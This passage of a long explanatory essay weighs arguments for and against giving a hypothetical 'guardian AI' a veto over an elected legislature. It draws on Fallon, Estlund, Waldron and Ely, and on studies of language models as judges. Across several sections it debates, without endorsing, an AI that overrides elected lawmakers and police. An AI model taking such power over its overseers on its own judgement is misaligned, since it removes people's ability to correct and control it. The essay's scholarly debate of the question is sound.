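Hershovitz thinks the theory fails for democracies. People judge a guitar teacher by their own progress, not by how she learned to teach, but they care how governments reach decisions and object to secret ones even when the results are good. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, also doubts that Raz can explain where democratic authority comes from. Another difficulty is that Raz's kind of authority varies from person to person. Hershovitz imagines a second patient, Dave, who is a doctor himself and may have no reason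 to defer to Andy's doctor. The AI might likewise have authority over a legislator who has never thought about police powers and none over a lawyer who has studied them for 30 years, yet the rule for the cells has to be the same for everybody.

### A council with a veto

The American philosopher Jason Brennan proposed an institution based on similar reasoning in his 2016 book *Against Democracy*. He values democracy as a tool for producing good results. He thinks voters have little reason to learn about policy, since a single vote almost never changes an election, and that other people suffer from their ignorance. He compares them to a jury that ignores the evidence, and thinks the defendant could fairly reject such a jury's verdict.

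Brennan discusses several forms of epistocracy, or rule by those who know more. One keeps the elected legislature and everyone's vote but adds a council of people who have shown their political knowledge, for instance by passing a demanding examination. The council could veto laws but not make them.

A guardian AI with a veto would be much like this council. The AI might even be better, since the people who pass such examinations would probably be richer than average and might share blind spots. But an examination mostly tests facts, and the 290 and the 210 could agree on every fact about police work while disagreeing about liberty. An AI could therefore get full marks without anyone learning much about its judgement of rights.

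### Which mistakes are worse

Most defenders of Brennan's council or a guardian AI would claim that it judges better than the legislature. Fallon (2008), an American constitutional lawyer, defends a veto without that claim in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*. He grants for the sake of argument that courts are no better than legislatures at identifying rights, but points out that the two can make different kinds of mistake.

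Fallon's main analogy is the criminal jury. In American federal trials, all twelve jurors must find the case proved beyond reasonable doubt before they can convict. A majority vote on the balance of the evidence would produce more correct verdicts overall, but it would also convict more innocent people. The system accepts more errors overall to have fewer of the worst kind. Fallon thinks that failing to protect a fundamental right is likewise usually worse than protecting it too much. If so, it makes sense to let either the legislature or a court stop a law that might violate one.

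He sees that this argument "risks proving too much", because it might also support a fourth veto, or a fifth, or a rule that every citizen must consent. He replies that the harm from overprotection counts too. Most people would free several guilty defendants to save one innocent person, but they would not free thousands. He also thinks a veto is most useful when the institution holding it notices things others miss. Judges see how a law affects particular people after it has passed. The custody AI would meet this condition, since it sees every arrest.

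Fallon calls his case "uneasy" because it depends on assumptions he does not try to prove. For example, he assumes that passing laws endangers rights more often than failing to pass them, and that a well-designed system of review would prevent more harm than it caused by overprotecting rights. He offers no formula for comparing these harms, but a simple one shows what his argument requires.

### Counting the errors

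If citizens challenge 100 laws and 20 of them violate rights, letting all 100 stand produces 20 errors. Suppose an AI reviews the laws and correctly judges 90% of each group, those that violate rights and those that don't. It strikes down 18 of the 20 violations and misses 2, but it also strikes down 8 of the 80 sound laws, for a total of 10 errors.

If only 5 of the 100 laws violate rights, the same AI makes things worse. On average it stops 4.5 violations, misses 0.5 and wrongly strikes down 9.5 sound laws, so there are 10 errors instead of the 5 there would be without it. It is also usually wrong when it intervenes, since 9.5 of the 14 laws it strikes down are sound. A voter whose law it blocked could accept that the AI is right nine times out of ten and still reasonably think it was probably wrong this time.

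These totals treat all errors as equally bad, which Fallon denies. Let *w* be the number of wrongly struck laws that would be as bad as one missed violation. Let *b* be the share of challenged laws that violate rights, and *a* the AI's accuracy. Without review, the weighted error per law is w·b. With review, missed violations contribute w·b·(1 − a) and wrongly struck laws contribute (1 − b)(1 − a). Subtracting one total from the other shows that review lowers weighted error when

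w·b·a > (1 − b)(1 − a)

The left side is the harm the AI prevents by catching violations, and the right side is the harm it causes by striking down sound laws. If 5% of laws violate rights and the AI is 90% accurate, the left side is 0.045w and the right side is 0.095, so review prevents more harm than it causes once w exceeds about 2.1. A weight of 3 therefore reverses the second result.

| Of 100 challenged laws | 20 violate rights | 5 violate rights |
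|---|---|---|
| Violations the AI stops | 18 | 4.5 |
| Violations it misses | 2 | 0.5 |
| Sound laws it strikes down | 8 | 9.5 |
| Errors without review | 20 | 5 |
| Errors with review | 10 | 10 |
| Weighted errors without review (w = 3) | 60 | 15 |
| Weighted errors with review (w = 3) | 14 | 11 |

When w is 1, the condition simplifies to a > 1 − b. The legislature passed all 100 laws and was right about a share of 1 − b of them, so the AI has to be right more often than the legislature. In the second example, the AI is right about 90% of the laws and the legislature about 95%, but the AI's veto is still worth having when w is 3. Fallon's argument can therefore hold even if the reviewer is right less often than the legislature, as long as one kind of error is much worse than the other.

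The same formula can take the argument too far. If w were 20 and 5% of laws violated rights, a reviewer that tossed a coin would pass the test, although for every 100 laws it would strike down an average of 47.5 sound ones to stop 2.5 violations. The legal scholar Frank Cross accepted something close to this, since he thought that even "a wildly incompetent court" would be a useful backstop. Fallon disagrees because such a court would strike down too many sound laws.

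The formula also helps to explain why one extra veto might be enough. Suppose a second AI, equally accurate and making its mistakes independently, reviewed the 86 laws that the first let through in the second example. On average, only 0.5 of those laws would violate rights, and the second AI would catch 0.45 of a violation while wrongly striking down 8.55 laws. It would be worth having only if a missed violation were more than 19 times as bad as a wrongly struck law.

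A more cautious AI could do better than both the more active one and no review. Fallon leaves open how strict review should be, and mentions an old proposal by the lawyer James Bradley Thayer that judges should strike down a law only when the legislature has made a clear mistake. Suppose an AI following this rule stopped only 3 of the 5 violations but struck down only 1 of the 95 sound laws. It would make 3 errors, compared with 5 if there were no review. If each missed violation counted three times as much as a sound law struck down, its total would be 7, compared with 11 for the more active AI. Whether a real system could be that selective is unknown, but people who care only about results still have good reason to want an AI that rarely intervenes.

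### Whose list of violations?

Citizens disagree about which laws violate rights, and this calculation can't be done until that is decided. A supporter of the detention law would count the AI's releases as a sound law wrongly struck down, while an opponent would count them as a violation stopped, so both could calculate correctly and reach opposite conclusions about the same AI. Waldron made this objection to judging decision procedures by their results, and Doherty and Pevnick quote him in *In Defense of Judicial Review* before replying.

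The weight w is just as disputable. In earlier work, Waldron treated taking part in self-government as a right in itself. If that right is as important as those in a typical bill of rights, wrongly striking down a law also violates a right, and w may be close to 1. Fallon thinks it reasonable to rank some individual rights higher, but says fully defending that view would take a very long argument.

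Fallon also says his argument does not apply when two fundamental rights conflict, because overprotecting one then means underprotecting the other. The detention law may be an example, since its supporters say that the people a plot would kill have rights too. Their claim depends on whether a killing by a private person should be weighed together with a wrong done by the state. Tushnet (2010), in *How Different are Waldron's and Fallon's Core Cases*, questions what he calls Fallon's "libertarian presupposition", which implies that private violations are less serious or less common than violations through legislation. If Tushnet's doubts are sound, releasing a bomber may be as bad as missing a violation, and the weight of 3 no longer applies. Fallon's argument works better against a law banning a small sect's prayers, because such a law would threaten one right without protecting anyone else's.

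Defenders of the AI could test it on cases that nearly everyone now agrees about, such as the 1857 *Dred Scott* ruling, in which the US Supreme Court held that Congress could not forbid slavery in the federal territories. Nobody should trust an AI that sided with the Court, but getting every such case right would be weaker evidence in its favour than it seemed, because modern training text includes what later generations concluded, and these cases are easier than disputed ones such as 30 days' detention.

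Researchers could also test the parts of the dispute that have checkable answers, such as whether the AI correctly predicts how many plots the police uncover when given more time, and whether its judgement changes when only the suspect's religion is different. An AI that failed these tests would be a bad guardian whatever one thinks about liberty. Even an AI that passed would have to decide how much liberty to give up for how much safety, which these tests don't measure.

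Doherty and Pevnick suggest comparing decision-makers' incentives, which people can do without agreeing on a theory of rights. They cite an early survey in which about 90% of Americans supported free speech whatever a speaker's views. In later data, only 43% would let an anti-American Muslim give a speech in their community. Legislators who want to be re-elected can therefore gain by restricting unpopular groups, while judges with life terms cannot. Their example is a 1975 Texas law that withheld state money for schooling children who were in the country illegally. The Supreme Court overturned it in 1982.

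Citizens' readiness to deny rights to people they dislike is a good reason to suspect some laws, possibly including detention laws, because suspects are rarely popular. But it is only one cause of error in legislatures, and it doesn't show that the alternative makes fewer errors overall. It also partly changes the subject, because a country with such citizens may not meet Waldron's third condition. Doherty and Pevnick acknowledge that they are defending judicial review for citizens as they are.

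People may also be unable to recognise a better judge. Placani explains that, for Raz, people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. *Authority and Expertise* develops a related objection to rule by experts, without denying that experts exist. On this view, an expert's authority makes up for other people's unreliability, so it fails if they are similarly unreliable when deciding whether to obey. A patient can often tell whether a doctor's patients recover, but a voter who can't reliably tell whether 30 days' detention violates liberty may be no better at identifying an AI that judges such questions correctly.

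### The expert and the boss

Even if all these problems were solved and everyone agreed that the AI judged rights better, the American philosopher David Estlund would still object. *Democratic Authority* (Estlund 2007) begins its first chapter with John Stuart Mill's remark that the wiser of two people has a claim to more weight, and that the difficulty is in finding out which one that is. Estlund thinks that finding out would not be enough, because knowing better does not give someone authority over others. People believe a weather forecaster with a good record, but they don't let her decide whether their outdoor weddings go ahead.

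Estlund argues that nobody may rule others by force without a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view. "Qualified" is meant to exclude plainly unreasonable views, but many others remain. A religious citizen may believe that liberty comes from God and that no machine can understand it. A secular citizen may accept the AI's record on old cases but think it gets the value of safety wrong. Neither is unreasonable, so by this test the AI's accuracy cannot justify its power to either of them. Equal votes do better on this test because they do not depend on ranking one person's judgement above another's.

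One reply is that a guardian AI does not rank citizens, since it puts a machine above all of them equally. This defence does not work for Brennan's council. Even for the AI it is only partly convincing, because the judgement of whoever chose how the AI would interpret liberty has counted for more than anyone else's.

Another reply is that the custody AI releases people from cells, and the person locked inside is the one most obviously owed a justification for the use of force. This is a strong point about detention, but it does not apply to every veto. A court or an AI that blocks a protective law exposes people to whatever that law would have prevented. The *Dred Scott* ruling was a veto that helped to keep people enslaved. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours, which left employers free to demand longer ones.

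Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, explains Estlund's distinction between legitimacy and authority. A state has legitimacy if it may issue and enforce its commands, and authority if its commands create duties. Even in the detention case, the AI needs more than permission to release a suspect, because it might have that permission without any power to oblige the police not to arrest him again. A guardian that overruled the legislature would also need the power to create duties.

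Estlund's requirement is also open to doubt. If an AI had been right about rights for decades, and people had later come to accept its judgments, refusing to trust it might start to look as unreasonable as refusing to believe in germs. Estlund can answer that patients who are wrong about germs may still refuse treatment. But a legislature decides for other people as well as itself, and parents have a much weaker claim to refuse treatment for a sick child than for themselves.

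An AI that only advised legislators could weaken the case for a veto, because legislators persuaded by its arguments would pass fewer laws that violate rights. Suppose its advice cut the share of such laws from 5% to 1%. With an accuracy of 90% and a weight of 3, the left side of the formula would be 0.027 and the right side 0.099, so the veto would do more harm than good. If legislators ignored good advice, the case for the veto would be as strong as before.

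### One model's mistakes

The formula uses average accuracy, so it doesn't account for how the errors are distributed. Suppose two reviewers are each right about 90% of the 100 laws on average. One makes ten unrelated mistakes. The other applies a single idea of liberty to every law, and that idea has a 90% chance of being right. If it is wrong, this reviewer strikes down all the sound laws and lets every violation stand. The formula treats the two reviewers as equal, but most people would regard the second as far more dangerous.

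A real model would lie somewhere between the two. If the custody AI gave too much weight to liberty, it would wrongly block not only the 30-day law but also a 20-day law and a 10-day law, and the same voters would lose each time. The legislature could not solve the problem by redrafting the law.

The AI and the legislature might also make the same errors. If legislators had used the same model to check their bills, the violations that got through would be the ones it was bad at spotting. It might then catch 1 of the 5 violating laws instead of 4.5 and still strike down 9.5 sound ones, so missing a violation would have to be 9.5 times as bad as striking down a sound law to justify the veto. Fallon's condition that a reviewer should notice different things is therefore especially important for an AI.

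Judges share some errors too. Fallon notes that they are almost all well-educated members of the upper or upper-middle classes, with similar professional training. An AI's defenders can add that engineers who found a shared mistake in the AI could correct it for all future cases at once. But somebody would have to recognise the mistake, and supporters and opponents of the detention law would disagree about whether it was one.

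### What each side has to concede

Anyone who would give the AI a veto because of its accuracy has to accept that it wrongs the voters each time it overrules them, even when it is right about the law. That wrong can be added to the total. In the second example with a weight of 3, review reduces the total from 15 to 11, a gain of 4, and the AI overrules the legislature 14 times. The veto is worthwhile only if each overruling, apart from the loss of the law itself, is less than about 0.3 times as bad as wrongly losing a sound law. In the first example the gain is 46 and the AI overrules the legislature 26 times, so the limit rises to about 1.8. Very large gains could outweigh the loss of equal say, but small ones probably could not.

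Supporters of the veto must also be willing to accept it when they disagree with the result. Someone who wants the veto because it would free detainees should ask whether she would accept it if the AI blocked a limit on working hours that she had campaigned for. If she would not, she agrees with this AI about detention but does not accept its authority.

Estlund and Waldron have to concede that results matter. Estlund's defence of democracy depends on the claim that it tends to make better decisions than chance would. Waldron admits that a real conflict would arise if outcome-related reasons favoured courts, and an AI could create that conflict. Many democracies already let independent central banks set interest rates because they expect better results, and Fallon cites the US Federal Reserve to show that people do not always regard such arrangements as unfair. He thinks a system designed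 to prevent rights violations gives citizens one more reason to respect its decisions, although he doubts that this could make up for having no democracy at all, as under a hereditary dictator.

Opponents of the veto could still argue that the results are too uncertain to count either way. Fallon replies that this judgement could also be wrong. If the AI would have stopped violations that the legislature missed, denying it a veto keeps some people locked up who should have been released.

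## How well do AI systems judge questions of rights, and do people accept their rulings?

The worked examples assumed that the AI judges 90% of laws correctly. To measure the real figure, researchers would need an agreed set of correct answers, and citizens disagree about what those are. Researchers have instead compared language models with judges, put the same question to a model in different ways, and looked for political slant. These tests can show that a model judges rights badly more easily than they can show that it judges them well.

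### Precedent without sympathy

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that 31 US federal judges had already taken part in. Participants decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Versions of the case file differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court had followed precedent (earlier rulings on the same question).

GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, much like those of law students who took the same test. The judges, by contrast, responded to sympathy rather than precedent. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model act more like a judge, but none worked.

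One case and 31 judges are a small basis for a conclusion, but later experiments point the same way. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports one that Posner described in an April 2026 lecture. In a dispute over which jurisdiction's law applied, human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

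The largest comparison is Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its six experiments produced about 50,000 decisions by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The people weighed the legal rule against fairness in the particular case, and the models did not. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide justly disregarded the rules. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the litigants made them only somewhat less rigid.

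Whether this is a strength depends on what judges are for. Formalists think judges should apply the rules regardless of who the defendant is, and on that view GPT-4o did better than the judges. Its indifference would be valuable in an AI that enforces rights, because one that freed only likeable suspects would fail the people who most needed it. Legal realists think that rules alone do not settle cases and that judges rightly fill the gap with experience and a sense of fairness. On that view, the judges may have noticed something that the students and GPT-4o missed. Posner asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He and Saran concluded that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on "jurisprudential questions that have stumped scholars for centuries".

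Formalism gives little guidance in the detention case, where no court has yet ruled on the law. Katz and Zamir's result is more worrying because, if it holds for constitutional questions, whether the custody AI is told to follow the law or to do justice could decide whether the suspect goes free. A human judge told to do one would probably still give some weight to the other.

Posner also doubts that a model's stated reasons are what produced its decision. This weakens the idea that the custody AI could answer to citizens by publishing reasons. He acknowledges that human judges' published opinions also often leave out what influenced their decisions. Since models learn law largely from those opinions, he thinks they may reproduce the official account of judging without whatever else shapes real decisions.

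### Borrowed answer keys

Models do well on legal tasks that have agreed answers. On 13 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best score on Vals AI's *LegalBench*, a large set of legal reasoning tasks, at 88.56%. This score does not measure the accuracy in Fallon's argument, because the benchmark does not test whether models can tell which laws violate rights.

Researchers can also check predictions against what happened. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* describes a bail algorithm, not a language model, that Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained on the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. In simulations on other cases, it could have cut missed court dates and re-arrests by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more crime. These gains are impressive, but the records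 could not show whether fewer crimes or fewer prisoners mattered more, so someone still had to choose.

Researchers often use experts' opinions as the standard when there is no outcome to check. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The correct sentence is unknown, so the study used the judges' average as its benchmark. All the models' sentences were closer to that average than the judges' were, and the study infers that the models are "closer to any plausible ground truth".

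Being closer to the judges' average than the judges themselves are shows that a model is more accurate only if that average is about right. Suppose three judges choose sentences of 4, 8 and 12 years, so their average is 8, and a model always chooses 7. The model is one year from the average, while the judges are typically 2.7 years from it. If the right sentence is 8 years, the model has done better. If the right sentence is 12 years, the model is wrong by 5 years and the judges by only 4 on average. On detention, the method would give the AI a better score for agreeing with the typical judge, which does not answer a voter who asks why judges should decide.

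In a blind comparison by Salinas et al. (2026), law professors preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to their colleagues' about 76% of the time. This is good evidence that the model explains law well. But a skilled lawyer could write an excellent opinion on either side of the detention law, and the better-written one could be wrong. Models do less well at reading legal wording as ordinary people do. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found at best a moderate correlation between the models' readings and people's.

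### Asking the same question twice

Consistency is easier to test than accuracy because testers don't need to know the correct ruling. If a model given the same case repeatedly rules for one side 70% of the time and the other side 30%, and only one side is right, the model must be wrong at least 30% of the time. A model that always rules the same way in that case is either always right or always wrong.

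*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three models by asking each the same 500 legal questions more than once. The models gave inconsistent answers about who should win on 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of the questions. A legal expert read pairs of opposing answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The law may support both sides of such questions, and good human judges might also disagree. Posner wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it" when a case is this close.

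These models are old by the standards of late 2026. In other tests, Katz and Zamir and the sentencing study both found that models vary less than people do.

Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the work of a guardian AI in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* They wrote 144 scenarios, with a model's help, in which a government limits a right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They translated these into seven more languages and asked eleven models for their views, scored from 1 (strongly rejecting the government's action) to 5 (strongly endorsing it).

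The same scenarios received higher scores in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Spanish. The older model GPT-3.5 averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. In a country with several official languages, a suspect's release could therefore depend on the language of his file. Scores also depended on whether a model gave a number or wrote a paragraph. Samway and colleagues compared eleven models with four people on 20 of the scenarios. No model differed significantly from the people when giving numbers, but nine did when writing paragraphs, mostly because they were more willing to limit rights. Four people are too few to represent human opinion, but the difference between the two formats is a flaw whether the models or the people are right.

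Instructions mattered even more. Samway and colleagues told the models to act as a "staunch defender of government authority", and then as a defender of individual rights. In English the average gap between the two was 3.1 points, out of a possible 4. Google's Gemma 3 27B went from 2.27 with no instruction to nearly 5 when told to defend the government. Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception, scoring only 2.4 under the same instruction. A ministry that controlled the custody AI's instructions could therefore turn many models into supporters of the detention law with one sentence. Critics of judicial review might find this reassuring, since the elected government would stay in charge, but an AI that changes sides so easily can't be relied on to protect anyone's rights.

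Models were also more willing to limit rights in an emergency, and more so after a natural disaster than during civil unrest. This may be reasonable, since many people think governments may do more in emergencies. But it becomes dangerous when the government can declare the emergency and the AI accepts its word.

*UDHRBench* (2026) shows how such a model might go wrong. Experts assessed 4,496 answers from ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Fanar to questions that challenge human rights. The models rarely rejected a right openly. When they failed to respect one, they usually appealed to efficiency, risk management or scientific neutrality, and a minister might defend 30 days' detention on the same grounds. The experts agreed closely with one another (0.801, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they may share a view of rights that many voters do not.

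### Slant, and whose model it is

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models to answer as American voters, legislators or Supreme Court justices. On 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026, every model they could place ideologically was to the left of Chief Justice John Roberts. Most still agreed about equally often with Republican and Democratic appointees, partly because the Court decides many cases nearly unanimously. Some models may also have learned the real outcomes in training.

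The slant was clearer on 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 American voters, where every model fell on the Democratic side overall. Aldahoul and colleagues found that on individual issues, about half of the models' positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. Rewording the instructions changed some answers but not the general pattern.

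Studies disagree about where the slant comes from. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models were mostly near the political centre before this training, and all three were close to strong Democrats after it. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) looked at 32 Supreme Court cases, including some on abortion and voting rights, and found that models' leanings strongly reflect the text they learned from but have no strong link with surveyed public opinion. Developers influence both the text and the later training, and voters control neither.

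A political slant does not by itself make an AI's rulings wrong. An AI that matched the average American voter of 1850 would have been a poor judge of slavery, and a liberal position on a disputed right may be the correct one. But a conservative voter who lost to a liberal-leaning AI could expect to lose again on many other issues, for reasons that began with how a company chose to train it.

Models from different companies sometimes disagree. Among eight that Aldahoul and colleagues compared closely, Claude took the most conservative positions on abortion and Gemini on climate. Choosing a supplier could therefore settle some disputes about rights in advance. Rizner makes a similar point about contract law in *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract*, writing that "the choice of large language model is now an exercise of legal judgment". Agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right,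 because they all lean the same way on the voter survey.

### Trusting a chatbot and obeying one

The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) describes a European survey in which a quarter of people preferred AI to politicians for making policy decisions. The best recent figures come from the Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project. The project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. The ninth round surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries.

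| View | Share of participants | Round |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives | 58% | 2025 index |
| AI could make better decisions on my behalf than my representatives | 37% | 2025 index; 36.6% in ninth |
| AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome | 28% | Earlier than ninth |
| Even if AI is more accurate, it should never decide the rules everyone lives under | 65.8% | Ninth |
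| Even if AI is more accurate, it should never set a criminal sentence | 70.6% | Ninth |

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* puts support for the second view at 58%, but the organisation's *How the World Lives with AI* puts it at 37%, and the ninth round supports the lower figure. The higher figure may come from confusing this question with the one about trust.

The 58% figure does not show that people endorse government by AI, because the questions on trust were about whether chatbots act in people's best interests. A chatbot helps its user and does not tax or imprison anyone. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* adds that participants trusted their chatbots but not the companies that make them, and a guardian AI would come from one of those companies.

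The ninth round is more useful because it asked people to assume that the AI was more accurate. About two thirds still said it should never decide the rules. These respondents seem to distinguish, as Estlund does, between knowing better and being entitled to decide. One of the most widely shared explanations was that humans should decide because they are the ones affected. When asked about community decisions, 3.7% wanted an AI to make them, while 49.7% wanted one that helped them understand the issues and left the decision to them. The Collective Intelligence Project warns that the survey is not a representative poll. The survey recruited participants online, and 67% were under 35.

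### A hearing before a machine

Experiments, unlike opinion surveys, can test how people react to a ruling. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two early ones. Participants thought proceedings before an AI judge were less fair than those before a human. The gap shrank when the AI gave the parties a hearing and when it made its decisions easier to interpret, and it may have disappeared in some circumstances, according to a summary by the New York State Bar Association (2024). The custody AI does neither, since it releases the suspect without hearing the police or explaining its decision to them.

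In three studies, Avery (2025, *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority*) found that people grant a court ruling less moral authority the more its judges used AI, and a statute less the more its legislators did. A legislature that relied on AI to write the detention law might therefore command less respect, relative to the custody AI, than it hoped. People's reactions may change as AI becomes more familiar, so neither result is a reliable guide to the next decade.

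None of these studies tested an AI that overrules an elected legislature, and no known experiment has. The closest is the question about overriding "established rules or authorities", where 28% agreed. It did not mention a vote by elected representatives, and it assumed that the AI had found a better outcome, whereas the two sides in the detention case disagree about whether the AI's outcome is better.

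Even overwhelming public support would not give the AI a right to overrule the 290 legislators. People may accept an authority because it has not yet ruled against them, or because it has persuaded them. Persuasion is a particular concern with AI because inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A custody AI that defended its releases in private conversations with voters might win support for a wrong ruling as easily as for a right one.

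Acceptance matters because a ruling does little unless people obey it. *Fair governance with humans and machines* cites research in which people who thought a government's procedures were fair were more likely to see its actions as legitimate and to obey the law. The custody AI can open a cell, but the police can arrest the same man again that afternoon. The AI in the election case needs more cooperation. Staff have to open the polling stations, candidates have to stand, and the losers have to treat the result as binding. Supporters of the postponement may refuse to do so if they think a machine called the election.

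## Is it different if the AI protects only elections, free speech and equal votes?

Someone who accepts the objections to giving an AI a general power over rights might still want to give it a smaller job. The AI would leave detention, abortion and taxes to the legislature, and step in only to keep elections regular, speech free and votes equal, so that people who lost an argument could try again. John Hart Ely developed the best-known version of this idea, for judges, in his 1980 book *Democracy and Distrust*.

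### The judge as referee

Ely started from the 1938 *Carolene Products* footnote, the source of Waldron's phrase "discrete and insular minorities". In that case the US Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on shipping "filled milk" (skimmed milk with added vegetable fat) between states, and Justice Stone's opinion told courts to trust legislatures on such economic matters. In the footnote he suggested that courts might be more suspicious of laws that seem to break a specific constitutional ban, laws that restrict the political processes normally used to repeal bad laws, and laws that reflect prejudice against such minorities.

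Ely argued that judges should use judicial review to protect the political process and minorities. Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes his two examples of a process that has broken down. In one, the people in office are "choking off the channels of political change" to stay in power and keep their opponents out. In the other, everyone has a voice and a vote, but representatives of the majority keep putting a minority at a disadvantage out of hostility or prejudice. Where neither has happened, Ely wanted judges to leave choices between values to elected politicians. He compared the judge to a referee, who punishes fouls but doesn't change the score to help the team he prefers.

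Ely applied this even to rulings whose results he liked. In 1973 he attacked *Roe v. Wade*, although he favoured legal abortion as a policy, because he could find no basis for the ruling in the Constitution. He defended the rulings of the 1960s that made states draw electoral districts with roughly equal populations. When the first of those cases reached the Court, Tennessee had not redrawn its districts since 1901, and legislators who owed their seats to the old map had little reason to replace it.

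The theory also depends on a claim about judges' competence. Ely thought that because judges never face re-election, they would notice rigged rules more readily than the politicians who benefit from them, though he did not think judges had special insight into values. Doerfler and Moyn (2022) describe his beliefs that courts will protect minorities and keep political change possible as "twin conjectures". The label is fair, since both are predictions about how judges will behave and could be wrong.

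### Why the election case looks easier

The postponement is almost a pure example of officials choking off political change, because the 290 legislators are using their majority to avoid the vote that might end it. An AI that keeps the polling stations ready takes no side on any policy, and if voters still support the 290, they can re-elect them on the original date. Bickel complained that judges defeat the will of the people's representatives, but here the AI's refusal would let the people themselves decide whether to keep those representatives.

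The detention law leaves everyone's vote intact, so an AI built on Ely's referee theory would hold suspects for the full 30 days. It could intervene only if something else were wrong, for example if the police used the law almost entirely against one despised community.

The boundary between the two cases can shift, though. Thirty days is as long as many election campaigns. If the police arrested forty opposition candidates a month before polling day, an AI told to protect elections would have good reason to free them. It would first have to judge whether the arrests were political, and it might release a candidate but keep holding a plumber when the police had the same evidence against both.

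### Deciding which procedures count

The Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe attacked this kind of theory in 1980, the year Ely's book came out, in *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories*. He argued that nobody can say which procedures a democracy needs without first deciding what people are entitled to. A general preference for open politics doesn't settle, for instance, whether prisoners, resident foreigners or 16-year-olds should vote.

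Protecting minorities raises the same problem. Ely accepted that laws against burglary are not suspect just because most people dislike burglars. But to tell burglars apart from victims of prejudice, a judge has to decide that burglary is wrong and that whatever the other group does is not. In 1980 about half of American states still treated gay sex as a crime, and many of their legislators would have classed gay men with burglars.

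A defender of Ely can reply that some procedures are beyond serious dispute. All sides say they want honest counting and elections held on schedule. This is a good answer for elections, but free speech and equal votes are much harder cases.

Protecting free speech can conflict with protecting elections. Congress once barred companies and unions from spending their funds on certain political broadcasts shortly before elections. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the US Supreme Court struck down the ban by five votes to four. The majority thought they were protecting political speech, while the dissenters thought the ban protected elections from money. Waldron lists limits on candidates' spending among the questions that elected representatives can settle by voting where there is no strong judicial review. An AI told to protect both free speech and fair elections would have to choose between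 them in such a case, and each side would accuse it of breaking its instructions.

A rule of equal votes does not determine where the district boundaries go. Suppose a region elects ten members and 60% of its voters support one party. Compact districts might give that party nearly every seat, if it leads in most neighbourhoods. A map that matched seats to votes would give it six, though some districts would have odd shapes. Another map could make eight seats evenly balanced by packing the party's surplus supporters into the other two. All three maps have districts of equal population, and each is fair in some sense. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the US Supreme Court decided, again by five to four, that federal judges should not police maps drawn for party advantage, because the majority saw no legal standard for deciding how much advantage was too much. Software can score thousands of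 maps in minutes, but someone must first decide what counts as a good map.

### If the ruling is correct, does democracy lose anything?

Dworkin's *Freedom's Law* (1996) can be used to defend the referee despite these disagreements. He argues that majority decisions have authority over people only if certain conditions hold, such as free speech and equal standing for every citizen. If a court correctly strikes down a law for violating one of these conditions, democracy loses nothing, because the majority had no authority to pass that law. If the court is wrong, democracy suffers, but it would suffer just as much if a legislature misjudged the conditions. Dworkin concludes that the risk of error is no reason to prefer legislatures.

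Waldron replies that people who disagree about what democracy requires need a fair way to settle that disagreement too. Excluding them is a loss even if the result is right. New Zealanders chose proportional representation in a referendum in 1993. If a court had imposed the same system, the electoral law would have been identical, but citizens would have had no part in making it. Dworkin could say that this loss is small next to decades of fairer parliaments. That may be true, but his argument depends on there being no loss at all.

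The symmetry also fails because some mistakes are easier to correct than others. Voters can replace a legislature that misjudges free speech, but not a court. In the election case, ease of correction favours the AI. If it wrongly insists on the original date, the country votes two years earlier than it needed to, but if it wrongly accepts the postponement, voters lose their means of punishing the legislators who arranged it. This seems to be the best argument for letting an AI guard the date of an election, but it does not extend to spending limits or electoral maps.

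Even so, postponing an election is sometimes right. Britain's Parliament put off the general election due in 1940 by passing a new Act each year from 1940 to 1944, and the country voted in July 1945. These Acts were ordinary legislation, and MPs used them to extend their own terms. An AI that refused every delay would have required Britain to hold an election during the Blitz.

### Romania annuls a vote

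In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled a presidential election to protect the electoral process. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had barely registered in the polls, had won the first round on 24 November with nearly 23%, after TikTok videos promoting him drew millions of views. He was due to face Elena Lasconi, the centre-right runner-up, in a run-off on 8 December.

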